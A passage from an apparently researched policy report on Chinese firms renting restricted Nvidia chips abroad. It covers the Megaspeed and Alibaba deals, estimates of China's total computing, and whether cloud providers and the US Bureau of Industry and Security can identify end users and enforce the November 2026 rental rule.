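These matches suggest that Megaspeed ordered both sets of machines to serve Alibaba. The GB300 systems alone would exceed the November rule's threshold by a factor of about 90.

Reuters could not establish which deals went ahead, who used the machines or whether anyone obtained the necessary US licenses. AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026), which carries the main Reuters story, adds that the records do not show Chinese companies using the chips remotely or any hardware reaching China.

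US officials began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. According to *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026), they asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of its direct and indirect sales to the company, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no-sell" list the next month. Megaspeed's order for the 249 GB300 systems, made through a server maker, is dated July 2025, after Nvidia had decided not to sell to it. Nvidia now says it does not plan to sell to Aivres either.

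On November 23, 2026, BIS added Megaspeed, five related companies and Apex to the Entity List. According to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diverting advanced chips, but did not say any diversion had occurred. The companies now need a license for every item subject to the EAR, and BIS will presume denial.

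Both companies deny wrongdoing. Alibaba says Apex "never diverted" restricted chips and will fight the listing (Stanciuc, *US blacklists Alibaba’s Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties*, 2026). Megaspeed has said since December 2025 that inspections by BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia found no evidence of violations (China Money Network, *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny*, 2026). BIS has not publicly endorsed that account, and its decision to list the company suggests it was not satisfied.

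### Other reported rentals

The evidence for other large rentals comes mostly from newspapers. Tan describes deals by Tencent and INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up. Tom's Hardware summarizes a Wall Street Journal report on ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. That report drew on unnamed sources and statements from Nvidia and the cloud company Aolani. 3DTested's *Chinese entities use restricted GPUs on Amazon and Microsoft cloud services* describes tender records, in which public institutions announce purchases.

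| Customer | Chips | Provider and place | Date | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, through Apex | 1,055 Blackwell systems, probably about 76,000 chips | Megaspeed, Southeast Asia | March 2025, running to March 2028 | Internal documents, with delivery and use unconfirmed |
| Alibaba, through Apex | 44,820 petaflops, probably about 17,900 GB300s | Megaspeed, Southeast Asia | Delivery due February 2026 | Internal documents, with delivery and use unconfirmed |
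| ByteDance | 36,000 B200s | Aolani, Malaysia | Planned, after H100 rentals that began in February 2025 | Unnamed sources and company statements |
| Tencent | 15,000 B200s | A Japanese cloud provider | December 2025 | Reported contract, cited by Tan |
| INF Tech | About 2,300 Blackwells | A data center in Indonesia | Reported November 2025 | Wall Street Journal report, cited by Tan |
| Shenzhen University | A100s and H100s, for about $28,000 | Amazon's cloud, through the reseller Yunda Technology | Not given | Tender records |

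ByteDance was also considering a cluster of more than 7,000 B200s in Indonesia. Nvidia said it had no objection to the Malaysian deal and considered it consistent with US export controls. Nvidia's statement makes the ByteDance case better supported than one based only on unnamed sources, although a planned cluster may still change or be cancelled.

The tender records are good evidence that Chinese institutions used American clouds, but the sums are very small. At Amazon's 2024 list price of about $98 an hour, $28,000 would pay for roughly 12 days on one server with eight H100s. Zhejiang Lab, a research institute developing its own language model, considered spending about $25,800 with Amazon but did not go ahead. Tan counts at least eleven state-linked entities that sought restricted technology through foreign clouds, though they may not all have obtained it.

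American companies also looked for larger Chinese customers. Osawa and Holmes report in *Google, Microsoft Help Chinese Firms Skirt Ban on Nvidia Chips* that Google and Microsoft were offering Chinese companies Nvidia servers in data centers outside China. There is much less information about how many chips those customers rented.

### Renting, smuggling and buying for someone else

Megaspeed's case is hard to classify. Investigators suspect it of smuggling, but its records mostly describe renting, which was generally lawful before November 2026.

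The suspicion arose partly because US officials noticed a mismatch between the number of chips Megaspeed had imported and the capacity of the data centers it had disclosed, according to a separate article in Tom's Hardware. The missing chips could be in China, but they could also be in storage or at undisclosed sites. The contract records include a seven-year agreement for 96 megawatts of data center capacity in Malaysia, enough to run several hundred GB300 systems. Only a physical inventory would settle the question, and Megaspeed says it has hired an American law firm to conduct one.

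The financing raises a different legal problem, because serving Chinese customers remotely could be unlawful if the provider did it on behalf of a Chinese company, according to the New York Times. Alibaba's deposits come to about $3.45 million per system, and Megaspeed agreed to pay about $3.8 million for each GB300 system, including extra components. Alibaba may therefore have paid most of the cost of its machines in advance.

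Alibaba also held a claim on some of Megaspeed's equipment. Cheong and Liang (2026), in *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny*, found that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary had pledged equipment to Apex in June 2024 as security for its contractual obligations. The pledge was still active in November 2026. It does not make Alibaba the owner, since a customer that pays billions in advance would reasonably want security. But together with the deposits, it would help BIS argue that Megaspeed bought the chips *for* Alibaba, and such a purchase could have required a license even under the 2023 rules.

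Smuggling also appears to be large. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates in *Diversion and resale* (2026) that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and investigative reports account for nearly 300,000 of the total, and the rest is an allowance for undetected cases.

Customs data provide similar evidence. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Differences in how two countries classify goods can cause such gaps, but this one is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

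Adding estimates of smuggled and rented chips can count the same chip twice. If a Malaysian company imports a server for a reported rental and then secretly sends it to Shenzhen, the server could appear in both totals. A control on rentals would not recover that server, since it is already in China.

### Estimates of the total

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimated that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, or a little over a million H100-equivalents. It used company disclosures and analysts' estimates to assign known chip sales to owners. The figure leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

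The newsletter ChinaTalk tried to include both. The first part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up four sources of computing, in H100-equivalents:

| Source | Central estimate | 90 percent range (for rented chips, the stated range) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases of foreign chips | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
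| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

Rented chips are the largest source, and the estimates for rented and smuggled chips are the least certain. ChinaTalk estimated a range for each known or reported cluster, then ran a simulation that repeatedly drew a value from every range and added the values. The biggest unknown was a ByteDance cluster that Oracle, an American cloud company, provides in the Malaysian state of Johor. ChinaTalk then multiplied the result to allow for undiscovered rentals. It chose the multiplier by judgment, so the range reflects the analysts' uncertainty rather than a measured error.

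A single news story can change such an estimate substantially. When prosecutors alleged that executives of the server maker Supermicro had plotted to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips to China, ChinaTalk raised its median for chips smuggled in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000. ChinaTalk built on a method that the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, had used for 2024. The center's median for that year was 140,000 chips, with a range of about 17,500 to 780,000.

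King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, sets much wider limits on the rented total. Her upper limit starts with about 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 through 2025. Removing sales to China and to companies that don't run clouds leaves 16 million, and removing the chips American AI developers use leaves 11 million. Adjusting for smaller buyers leaves about 9 million available to rent. Chinese companies would reach this limit only if they rented every one of those chips.

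For her lower limit of 670,000, King counted what journalists and companies have reported, and she thinks the true figure is probably near it if those reports are accurate. ChinaTalk's estimate of a million is fairly close, but the two estimates are not independent because both rely heavily on press reports about the same few companies.

As a rough check, the deals in the table of reported rentals would supply just under 400,000 H100-equivalents if they all went ahead in full. About half of those would come from Alibaba's 1,055 systems. The total excludes Oracle's cluster for ByteDance and any customers that reporters have not found. A figure between 600,000 and a million is therefore plausible, but several million would require a great deal of unreported renting.

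ChinaTalk also estimated China's total from the work its chips do. In the second part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, the calculation starts with the equivalent of 237,000 H100s running constantly to serve finished models and other AI systems. It divides this by 55 percent, because chips in service are often idle, and adds 128,000 for training. The result is about 558,000 chips. It then assumes that only 20 percent of all Chinese AI chips are working at any moment:

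558,000 ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million

This matches the first estimate almost exactly, but the match is weak evidence. ChinaTalk gives a range of 1.9 to 5.6 million, depending on whether 30 or 10 percent of chips are in use. The calculation also seems to count idle time twice, because the 558,000 already includes idle chips. Dividing only the computing actually in use, about 271,000 H100-equivalents including training, by 20 percent gives 1.4 million. The chip count is therefore the better guide to China's total, despite its uncertainty.

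All these figures may already be too low for late 2026, because data centers in the region have grown quickly. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* estimates the capacity of one campus in Johor from satellite images, cooling equipment and company disclosures. The estimated capacity rose from 34,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 to 584,000 in October 2026. Epoch AI does not know who owns the chips, and the campus may serve customers from many countries. But the estimate shows that Malaysia now has room for much larger rentals than those in the early reports.

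### What the chips are for

Chinese companies use some of the rented chips to train new models. Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models in Southeast Asian data centers by November 2025, according to *China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025), a Financial Times story in The Irish Times. OODA Loop's *China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* notes that the story relied on two people with direct knowledge. They said offshore training had increased steadily since April 2025, when the US government restricted sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China.

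ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use this computing for large-scale training, because of delays in sending data. Such delays would seriously hinder training one model across several countries. But chips in a single building near Kuala Lumpur exchange data locally, and engineers in Shanghai only need to send instructions and receive results.

Moving training data abroad takes more effort, but companies have found ways to do it. Fortune (2025) recounts a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data and planned to bring the finished models home. Malaysia's government said it was checking the report.

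INF Tech's rental of 2,300 Blackwells was large enough to train a model like DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek trained that model on 2,048 H800s, and 2,300 B200s would do the same amount of work in about three weeks at similar efficiency. Tan argues that INF Tech's chips were enough to adapt advanced models but far too few to train new ones, which is true of the largest models of 2026 but not of a model like DeepSeek-V3. INF Tech said it was using the chips for finance and science, so its rental does not show that a company of that size was building such a model.

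Training probably takes up a small share of China's computing. ChinaTalk's figures imply that it accounts for about an eighth of the work Chinese AI chips do over a year. Serving models to businesses uses about 50,000 H100-equivalents running constantly, and recommender systems use about 30,000. These estimates are rough, partly because companies disclose little about business use, and they cover all Chinese computing, not only rented chips.

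The rented share is probably weighted more toward training, since companies rent the newest chips and training needs them most. No public source gives the split, so it is unclear how much rented computing falls under the November rule's exception for recommender systems.

### How much a cutoff would slow Chinese developers

Johnson reports that BIS says the November restrictions will undermine Chinese companies' ability to train advanced models on American chips. Nobody has yet measured how much the restrictions do this, and most of their effects are still to come.

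If Chinese companies lost everything they rent and replaced none of it, their total computing would fall from 2.8 million to 1.8 million H100-equivalents, or by about 36 percent, according to a rough calculation from ChinaTalk's chip count. The low and high estimates for rentals, with the other sources unchanged, give a loss of between 25 and 50 percent. If their remaining computing then doubled every year, they would return to the old total in about eight months, or between five months and a year across that range. That growth rate is an assumption, and a company's models do not improve in strict proportion to its chips.

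The total understates how serious the loss would be for training. Rented clusters contain Nvidia's newest chips and come with Nvidia's support. Nvidia does not service smuggled chips, and analysts are unsure how close Chinese chips come to their advertised speeds. ByteDance's planned Malaysian cluster would supply the equivalent of about 90,000 H100s, compared with ChinaTalk's estimate of 128,000 for all dedicated training in China. Either that estimate is too low or a few foreign clusters make up a large part of China's best training capacity.

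A cutoff would also affect some companies much more than others. Tan reports that Alibaba and ByteDance appear to have relied mainly on rented Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia to train their most advanced models. A full cutoff could delay each company's next large training run until it assembled another cluster. A developer that trains mostly on its own chips in China would lose little directly, although it might face more competition for the chips available there.

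The cutoff will be incomplete because the November rule leaves out some rentals and BIS can license others. Listing a provider also does not stop it from running machines it has already installed, though Liang notes that listed companies may struggle to get spare parts.

A limit on rentals would also push Chinese companies toward substitutes such as smuggled chips, Chinese chips and methods that need less computing. When the US government restricted the H20 in 2025, they similarly moved more training abroad, and ChinaTalk thinks they probably bought more smuggled chips too.

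The most important substitute for rented computing could be chips that the US government licenses for sale to China. In May 2026, King reported that companies in China could apply to buy H200s, with licenses reportedly limited to 75,000 chips per customer. A license for that many chips would replace most of the computing in ByteDance's planned Malaysian cluster. But Chinese buyers had not yet received large numbers of H200s when ChinaTalk made its estimate, and Tan describes Beijing's response to the offer as lukewarm.

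Sales of stronger chips would offset even more of the loss. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, estimated that a training cluster built from B30As, a reduced version of Nvidia's Blackwell chips meant for China, would cost only about 20 percent more than an equally powerful one built from B300s. If Washington approved such sales while restricting rentals, Alibaba and ByteDance could move their largest training runs back to China, and the cutoff would mainly affect data centers in Southeast Asia.

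## Whether cloud companies and the Bureau can identify the users

A license requirement for Chinese customers works only if someone in the supply chain knows who the customer is. Identifying the customer is easy in the largest deals, because a company that buys 15,000 chips to serve Tencent knows who it is working for. It is much harder when the customer rents a smaller cluster through a subsidiary or reseller, particularly if the customer wants to hide its identity.

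### Following one order

Several companies can be involved in giving a remote user access to chips. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix, a Megaspeed subsidiary, ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a Johor data center owned by the Malaysian group YTL. The machines often come from a server maker, so Nvidia may be another step removed from the user.

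Suppose the Malaysian firm in the Kuala Lumpur example orders a thousand H100s, then rents them to a Singapore reseller whose only customer is the Shanghai company.

**The chip seller** sees the order, the delivery address and the source of the payment, but not who logs in later. The November 2026 rule requires it to investigate the Malaysian firm's ownership. BIS had already told exporters in May 2025 to verify buyers' incorporation dates, ownership and data center capabilities, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Bureau of Industry and Security adopted industry guidance on preventing diversion*. Under the EAR's general guidance, an exporter that sees no warning signs can usually accept what its customer says, but doing so is risky for AI chips because the rule calls for "robust due diligence."

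**The data center operator** sees much more, including the rental contract, the invoices, the user accounts and the network addresses people connect from. If it switches chips from a Malaysian bank to the reseller, it has to find out whom the reseller serves. But "the operator" may be two companies, as in Johor. A landlord that provides space, power and cooling knows its tenant but may know nothing about the tenant's customers. The duty to get a license can fall on either company, so they may disagree about which of them must apply.

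The reseller knows the Shanghai company's name but has a commercial reason to keep it secret, because the Malaysian operator could otherwise offer the customer a lower price directly. The license requirement still applies if the reseller stays silent, but it is harder for the operator to recognize. The operator can refuse the contract unless the reseller names its customers, agrees to audits and promises not to pass the chips on to anyone else.

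The customer knows who the users are, but the rule does not require it to volunteer this information. BIS could impose such a requirement under H.R. 2683 but would struggle to enforce it against a customer in Shanghai.

Latham & Watkins advises providers to screen their customers, check the locations of their internet addresses, control who has accounts and log what those accounts do. These measures would catch a careless customer, but a more careful one can evade them by routing its connection through Singapore or stationing a few engineers there. Location checks also produce false alarms, as when an engineer from a Malaysian bank logs in during a business trip to Shanghai.

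### Finding the ultimate parent

Chip sellers have had some practice tracing owners under the 2023 headquarters test, but they now have to trace the owners of their customers' customers as well.

A check normally starts with the company that signs the contract and works upward through its shareholders. Singapore's company register lists shareholders, but the next company up may be in the British Virgin Islands or the Cayman Islands, whose registers do not publish their names. The operator then depends on documents from the customer, such as an ownership chart and a signed statement, and cannot easily tell whether a shareholder holds the shares for someone else.

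The place of incorporation can also mislead. Alibaba's parent company is incorporated in the Cayman Islands and has its headquarters in Hangzhou, so a check of only the country of registration would not identify it as Chinese. Alibaba is well known to be Chinese, but the same structure is common among smaller Chinese technology companies that a data center operator in Malaysia may never have heard of. Some of these companies also control their operating businesses through contracts rather than shares, so a search for majority shareholders would miss the connection.

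Ownership can also change after the check. A customer that passes in January may sell itself to a Chinese company in June, so an operator with a five-year contract has to check again. American banks face a similar problem with the owners of company accounts, but they have large compliance departments and decades of experience, which a data center firm founded in 2023 may lack.

In September 2025, BIS issued a separate rule on ownership. It extended the restrictions on companies on the Entity List and a list of military users to any company that those listed companies, individually or together, own 50 percent or more of. An exporter that knew a listed company owned part of its customer, but not how much, had to find out or get a license. BIS suspended the rule for one year from November 10, 2025, so it was due to apply again from November 10, 2026, unless BIS extended the suspension.

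The ownership rule would matter if Apex or Megaspeed set up new subsidiaries, since the Entity List names only the existing ones. It would add little for a Shanghai company with no listed owner. Such a company falls under section 744.24 because of where it is headquartered, and finding the location of its headquarters requires the same search through the shareholders.

### Knowledge and negligence

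BIS can infer knowledge from a company's conscious disregard or willful avoidance of the facts. The "high probability" standard has been in the EAR since 1996 and resembles one in American anti-bribery law, according to Compliance & Enforcement, a New York University law blog. Prosecutors use the anti-bribery standard against companies that pay bribes through an agent and avoid asking what the agent does with the money. A data center is in a similar position when a reseller will not name its customer.

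The Bureau of Industry and Security's warning signs for AI chips come mainly from its *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). Reed Smith's *BIS Plans to Rescind Biden-Era AI Diffusion Rule* lists residential addresses and sudden jumps in orders among them. Crowell & Moring's *US Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* adds buyers that give no installation address and data centers that cannot confirm they have the necessary infrastructure.

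BIS wrote this guidance to stop smuggling, and some of its warning signs do little to detect renting. A smuggler may have an empty warehouse with no power supply, but the Malaysian firm has a real building and address and plenty of electricity, and the chips stay there. The signs that would reveal the Shanghai company are in the rental contract and the login records, which the chip seller does not have.

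Suppose the Singapore reseller is four months old, gives an apartment as its address, and has been renting 50 H100s but now wants a thousand. The table shows how the Malaysian firm would probably fare under each standard, assuming a court applied the bill's word "negligent" to providers. The bill's text leaves unclear whether the word covers them.

| What the Malaysian firm does | Knowledge, under the rule | Negligence, under the bill |
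|---|---|---|
| Sees these signs and asks nothing | Arguable | Yes |
| Asks for the customer's name, is refused and signs anyway | Probable | Yes |
| Asks, and accepts convincing forged papers naming a Korean customer | No | Probably not |
| Sees later that most logins come from Shanghai, then supplies another thousand chips | Probable for the second thousand | Yes |

The standards differ most in the first row. The signs suggest that the reseller has a large hidden customer, but they give little indication of the customer's nationality. BIS would have to argue that the firm suspected a Chinese company and deliberately avoided finding out. Reed Smith notes that BIS warned companies against this kind of "self-blinding". Under a negligence standard, BIS would need to show only that a reasonable operator would have asked before handing over a thousand machines.

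The timing of the evidence also matters, because Section 744.24 depends on what a party knows at the time of the transaction. If the Malaysian firm first sees the Shanghai logins three weeks after the rental begins, the logins are weak evidence of what it knew when it signed. They are much stronger evidence of what it knows when it later adds chips or renews the contract.

BIS can normally collect a civil fine without proving fault, but section 744.24 requires a license only if the party has knowledge, so BIS has to prove that knowledge to collect a fine under that section.

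The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could lower the standard without Congress, because its own regulations define knowledge. In 2004 it proposed adding a "reasonable person" standard and replacing the phrase "high probability", but it did not adopt the change. It could revive the idea for large computing contracts alone, or presume knowledge in particular circumstances. According to Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement*, the May 2025 guidance contains the first warning of such a presumption. BIS might, for example, presume that a new reseller is serving a restricted customer if the reseller refuses to name its customers.

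BIS has already avoided the problem for new chips going to Malaysia and the four other named countries. The separate license requirement there applies regardless of what the seller knows, so BIS can demand the final customers' names before approving the sale. In Japan, where Tencent reportedly rented its 15,000 chips, BIS still depends on what the seller and the operator know.

### What a provider can tell about the work

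Billing records are enough to show how much computing a customer has. An operator that has assigned 760 H100s to one account can compare that total with the rule's threshold without looking at any code or data. It is harder to tell what the chips are doing, which matters because of the exception for commercial recommender systems.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues, 2024) argues that most providers already have information that can show how much computing a job has used and whether it is large-scale training or inference (running a finished model), without revealing the content of a customer's work. A training run typically keeps a fixed block of chips busy for weeks, with regular bursts of traffic between them, and sends little data outside until it finishes. A service that answers users' questions is busier in the daytime and steadily exchanges small messages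 with the internet.

Telling a recommender system from a language model is harder, because companies train and run both. But traditional recommenders have a recognizable pattern. They store enormous tables of numbers describing users and products and spend much of their time looking up entries, so their chips move a lot of data and do relatively little arithmetic. Training a language model consists mostly of multiplying large blocks of numbers, which uses far more of a chip's computing power.

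Newer recommenders are losing that pattern. The Chinese video company Kuaishou reported in its *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) that training an older ranking model used only 4.6 percent of its chips' peak computing power. Training OneRec, which works more like a language model, used 23.7 percent, which Kuaishou presented as close to the efficiency of language models. A provider checking a customer's claim to the exception could therefore mistake the training of a genuine recommender for that of a chatbot.

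Researchers have tested automatic identification mostly in easier conditions. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang et al., 2022) released processor and memory records from a university cluster so that others could try to identify which type of neural network each job was training. The networks handled images, text and graphs such as molecules. None made shopping or video recommendations, and nobody was trying to disguise them. There is no established error rate for the distinction BIS's exception requires. A provider could probably recognize an older recommender if it had detailed measurements from the chips, but it could not reliably tell a new one from a language model of similar design.

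Even a good test would produce many false alarms if most customers were honest. Suppose 100 customers claim the exception and five of them are really training language models. A test that is right 95 percent of the time for both groups would flag nearly all five cheats and about five of the 95 honest customers. About half the flagged customers would have done nothing wrong, so the provider would still have to investigate each one.

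Some providers cannot take these measurements. A landlord sees a tenant's electricity use and perhaps the volume of its network traffic. A company that rents out whole machines without any of its own software on them sees little more unless it adds monitoring equipment. A customer can also try to deceive the provider by running dummy work to change the pattern, though that wastes expensive computing time.

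Providers can combine weaker evidence. A company with 200 million shoppers has an obvious need for a recommendation system, unlike a chatbot company with no shop. The provider can ask how many chips the system needs, write the permitted use into the contract and reserve the right to inspect a sample of the jobs. These steps would not catch every misuse, but they would make it hard for the customer to call a months-long language-model run an innocent mistake.

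### BIS's staff, budget and cases

BIS has a small budget and staff for this job. Congress gave it $235 million for fiscal 2026, which ended in September. That was up 23 percent from $191 million the year before, but well short of the roughly $300 million the administration had requested. The budget was about a fifth of what Tencent reportedly agreed to pay for one cluster. BIS had between 500 and 600 employees in the mid-2020s, and they handled everything from machine tools to firearms, as well as AI chips.

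Only about a dozen of the Bureau's officers work abroad. The Center for a New American Security noted in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that a single officer covered Southeast Asia and Australia. That officer can visit a data center and count servers, if the host government allows it. A count can reveal missing chips, but not who is using the rest. To find the Shanghai company, the officer would need contracts and login records, which a Malaysian firm might not want to hand over.

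Licensing also takes time. In fiscal 2023, BIS handled 37,943 applications in an average of 38 days and denied 2 percent. In August 2025, an official told Reuters that the backlog was the worst in more than 30 years. At the 2023 average, an operator wanting an answer by the rule's deadline of February 17, 2027 would have to apply by January 10. An application involving a thousand H100s and a Chinese customer would probably take longer than average, because other departments usually want to review such cases.

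BIS and the Justice Department have brought some substantial cases over chips and the tools for making them:

- In February 2026 Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million for sending chipmaking equipment to the Chinese chipmaker SMIC by way of South Korea. The fine was about twice the value of the shipments, the legal maximum.
- In July 2025 Cadence Design Systems agreed to pay more than $140 million in civil and criminal penalties over sales of chip-design tools to a Chinese military university.
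- In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas businessman and his company had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s.
- In November 2024 GlobalFoundries, an American chipmaker, agreed to pay $500,000 for sending $17 million of chip wafers to a company on the Entity List. It had reported the shipments itself, and blamed a data-entry error that kept its screening software from checking the recipient.

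All of these cases involved shipped goods, so investigators could work from invoices and customs records. The two largest defendants were also American companies with a lot to lose. A rental case would require evidence of what a foreign operator knew about its customer, and much of that evidence would be in Malaysia, Singapore and China. The GlobalFoundries case also shows how a large company with a screening system can miss a customer already on a public list.

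Two senators proposed modest help for BIS in August 2026. One of their bills would let it hire up to 25 outside specialists at a time, according to IANS's *US senators target China tech loopholes* (2026). Another would give the government 10 years instead of five to bring cases under ECRA, because smuggling operations often take longer than five years to uncover and prosecute. For rentals, the longer period could matter more than the hiring, since a contract signed in 2026 may run until 2031. Neither bill would give BIS a large permanent staff in the countries where the data centers are.

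Foreign governments could help identify users. After BIS put Megaspeed and Apex on the Entity List, Malaysia advised its data centers not to host, lease space to or serve the seven listed companies (CNA, *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms*, 2026). Malaysian officials can inspect a building in Johor far more easily than BIS can. But a data center can follow the advice by checking customers against a list of seven names, which does not help it recognize a Chinese customer behind a new reseller.

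### What more authority would change

More authority would still be useful without more staff when the customer is already known. Under H.R. 2683, BIS could write to an American cloud company and tell it to stop renting H100s in Virginia to a named Shanghai company. The provider would have the records, BIS could subpoena them, and the provider would probably comply without a long investigation. A few such letters could affect tens of thousands of chips.

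If Nvidia refuses to supply data centers that cannot name their customers, it will do much of BIS's checking. But an operator set up to serve one hidden customer may never need more chips, and neither a broader statute nor a negligence standard would reveal that operator to BIS.

BIS would probably find it easier to identify hidden customers with investigators in Southeast Asia and a requirement that operators keep records of their final users than with the power in H.R. 2683 alone. Neither the January 2024 identification proposal nor the Cloud Security Act would impose that requirement on an independent Malaysian firm. BIS could make record-keeping a condition of each license to send chips to Malaysia, but it would still need people to read the records.

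H.R. 2683 provides no money for that work, and BIS could easily make the shortage worse by requiring a license for every foreign customer of a cloud company. Its staff would then spend most of their time approving applications from banks and universities. A requirement limited to large clusters and customers with a known Chinese parent would produce far fewer applications, leaving staff more time to look for companies that had not applied.
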